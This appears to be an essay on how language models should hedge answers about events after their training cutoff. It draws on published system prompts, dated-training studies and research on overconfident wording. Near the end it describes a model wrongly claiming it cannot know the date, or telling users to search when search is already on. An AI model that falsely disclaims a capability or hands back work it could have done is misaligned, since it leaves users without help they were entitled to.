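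Giving a probability doesn't necessarily break the rule. "That would be very surprising, and I can't check it" expresses doubt without denying anything. The October 2024 prompt came closer to forbidding such answers, because it included an instruction not to speculate about current events, especially ongoing elections. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't include that ban. Its instruction to admit ignorance instead of guessing applies only when the model has no real basis for an answer, and knowing how often ministers resign is a basis. The current prompt therefore allows estimates, though it doesn't include an instruction to give them.

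There is a reasonable case for leaving out judgments about whether a claimed event is plausible. Models may be bad at making them, and the surprising events that users ask about often did happen. Suppose a model is given 100 claims about post-cutoff events and denies the ten it finds least plausible. If half of those ten are true, it correctly warns five people and tells another five that a real event didn't happen. A neutral model does neither. A model that answers "this seems unlikely to me, but I can't check" provides most of the benefit and does less harm, since the second group gets an expression of doubt instead of a denial. The rule seems to work well for preventing flat verdicts, but it is a weaker reason to withhold an estimate.

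### One event supplied in advance

Claude Opus 5's system prompt has a general rule against confirming or denying claims about events after May that the model can't verify. Anthropic made an exception for the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, using the notice mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), which gives the 24 July version of the prompt, the model should confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" if someone asks, and not deny that the suspension happened.

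Willison (2026) quoted the notice on his blog and said its purpose was to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. Without the notice, a model following the general rule would have had to stay neutral on whether its own developer had withdrawn a product, and users could have thought it was being evasive.

The notice is a good example of a qualified answer, with exact dates, a link to the company's statement and advice to look for newer information. But someone has to write such a notice for each event and revise it when the situation changes. A company can do that for a few events that many users will ask about, but it can't cover every event of the kind, such as each resignation of a minister.

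The measures from Google and OpenAI described earlier help a model get the date right. A model with all of them still needs a way to word an answer about a minister when its latest information about that minister is from June.

### Teaching a model what changes

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model can reasonably expect Alaska's capital to be the same in twenty years but has almost no chance of predicting who will be governor then. The model should therefore be more confident about the capital than about the governor.

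Researchers trained two versions of Google's T5 model on news articles from 2010 to 2018, one on the text alone and the other on the text with a prefix such as "year: 2014". On facts about 2019 and 2020, the dated version scored 22.2 and the undated one 19.8, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the correct answers. The dated version did better because it was better at carrying over facts that had not changed since 2018. Neither version could predict the facts that had changed.

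The results on confidence matter more for hedging. The researchers re-asked questions that the models had answered correctly for 2018, for each year up to 2029. Confidence in the old answer fell as the year in the question got later. In the dated version, it fell faster for facts that had changed during the previous decade than for facts that had stayed the same, so that model had apparently learned that facts that changed in the past are likely to change again.

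They also wrote 86 sentences about the future, each with a city or country missing. Some answers should never change, such as the Space Needle's city. Others change every few years, such as an athlete's city, or may change every year, such as the location of the NBA All-Star Game. Both versions were least certain about the answers that change often and most certain about the ones that never do. The dated version's uncertainty about facts that rarely or never change stayed fairly flat until 2022 and then began to rise, although it should not rise for a fact like the Space Needle's location. A T5 model without the news training was equally confident for every year.

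This is a small test, and Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of sentences may have biased it. Their measure of uncertainty also depends on how many answers are possible, and an event that could be in any country has more possible locations than an American football team. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can learn from dated text which facts are likely to last. *TiMoE* (2025) later built the date into the model itself by combining parts trained on different periods and switching off those from after the date in question. Its best versions were about 3% ahead of ordinary models of similar size on questions whose answers depend on the date.

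Zhao and colleagues also tried putting the year in Llama 2's prompt, adding "as of year 2022" to each question and including five example questions with their 2022 answers. The model's score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.4, almost as high as the 27.9 it reached after fine-tuning on 2022 answers. For this model at least, a date in the prompt changed which stored facts it used.

But some facts from 2022 weren't in the model's memory, and pushing it towards that year could make it invent an answer instead of giving an old one that was once correct. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried a third method, *adaptive fine-tuning*. For each training question, they worked backwards from 2022 to the latest year for which the model could produce the right answer. They then trained it to begin its response by naming that year.

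| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Score against 2022 answers | Score against the best-fitting year's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Year and examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

In the second column of scores, an answer gets credit if it was right in any year from 2000 to 2023. Adaptive fine-tuning scored highest in this column, but its score for 2022 was slightly lower. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, because a user who knows that an answer is from 2020 can decide whether it is recent enough. However, the scores are based only on the answer, so they don't show whether the model named the right year.

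### Too little hedging and too much

*TIME* (2026) observes that most of the earlier research it surveys treats time as a property of facts. A model can represent that property well and still word its answers badly. The more recent studies of wording cover hedging in general, but their results probably apply to answers that may be out of date too.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (25%) than when they were right (11%), but the difference was too small to be much use. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. Given one wrong and one correct answer chosen at random, a reader could use the degree of hedging to identify the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

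The same study included questions that lacked information needed to answer them. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and only 27 included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing. "Who is the finance minister?" is similarly incomplete if the model doesn't have the current date. A model that answers as of its training cutoff without mentioning the cutoff is making an unstated assumption about the date.

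Training can help a model express its uncertainty, but it may also make the model too cautious. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tuned models to make the wording of their answers match their internal confidence, and the match improved. The training made some results worse, mostly on questions where the model had been highly confident. One version then stated confidence levels that were too low, and another gave answers that were not decisive enough.

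Elbadry and colleagues found that models are about as confident in outdated facts as in current ones. To hedge in the right places, even a model whose wording perfectly matches its confidence also has to take into account how often such facts change and how much time has passed.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people tend to trust confident answers too much, so developers can't count on users to make up for a model's overconfidence. Adding "probably" to an answer that could be out of date may protect people who would never have thought to ask how old the information was.

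### Dates, clocks and searches

The easiest remedy is to put the date in the prompt, but developers have to decide where. Anthropic put it near the beginning of its July 2024 prompts, whereas the Fable 5.1 prompt gives it only once, a few lines from the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out this placement and thinks it makes sense because of caching. A service can process the opening of a prompt once and reuse the result whenever another conversation starts with the same text. The reuse ends at the first difference, so a clock time at the top would force the service to process everything after it again. A developer who wants the date near the top can reduce this reprocessing by giving only the day, which changes once every 24 hours.

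A date in the prompt doesn't give the model information about what has changed since its training cutoff, and the date can become outdated in a conversation that continues for days. The model may also fail to use the date, as the mismatched verb tenses in the tests by van Adrichem and colleagues showed.

A clock tool gives the right time even in a long conversation, but the model has to call it and may not know that it has one. In the Opus 4.7 prompt from November 2026, Anthropic tells the model that the list of tools it can see is incomplete, and that it should look up others, including some for live data, before claiming that it lacks a capability. A model that says "I have no way of knowing the date" can therefore be overconfident too.

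Search is the only one of these remedies that can show who the minister is now, although Walters and colleagues found that a model may read only the snippets and repeat the old answer. The published Fable 5.1 instructions often leave it to the user to turn on search in the app's settings. When search is already on, the model should use it before answering, since telling the user to look it up gives them work the model could have done. The published instructions may be incomplete, because Fable 5.1's answers to Willison's questions described further blocks of instructions, including some about web search, that Anthropic adds to the prompt but doesn't publish.

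An answer from a search may also need a date, which should be the source's date rather than the training cutoff. If the model finds the minister's name on a government page last updated in September, it should say "as of September", even if it ran the search this morning.
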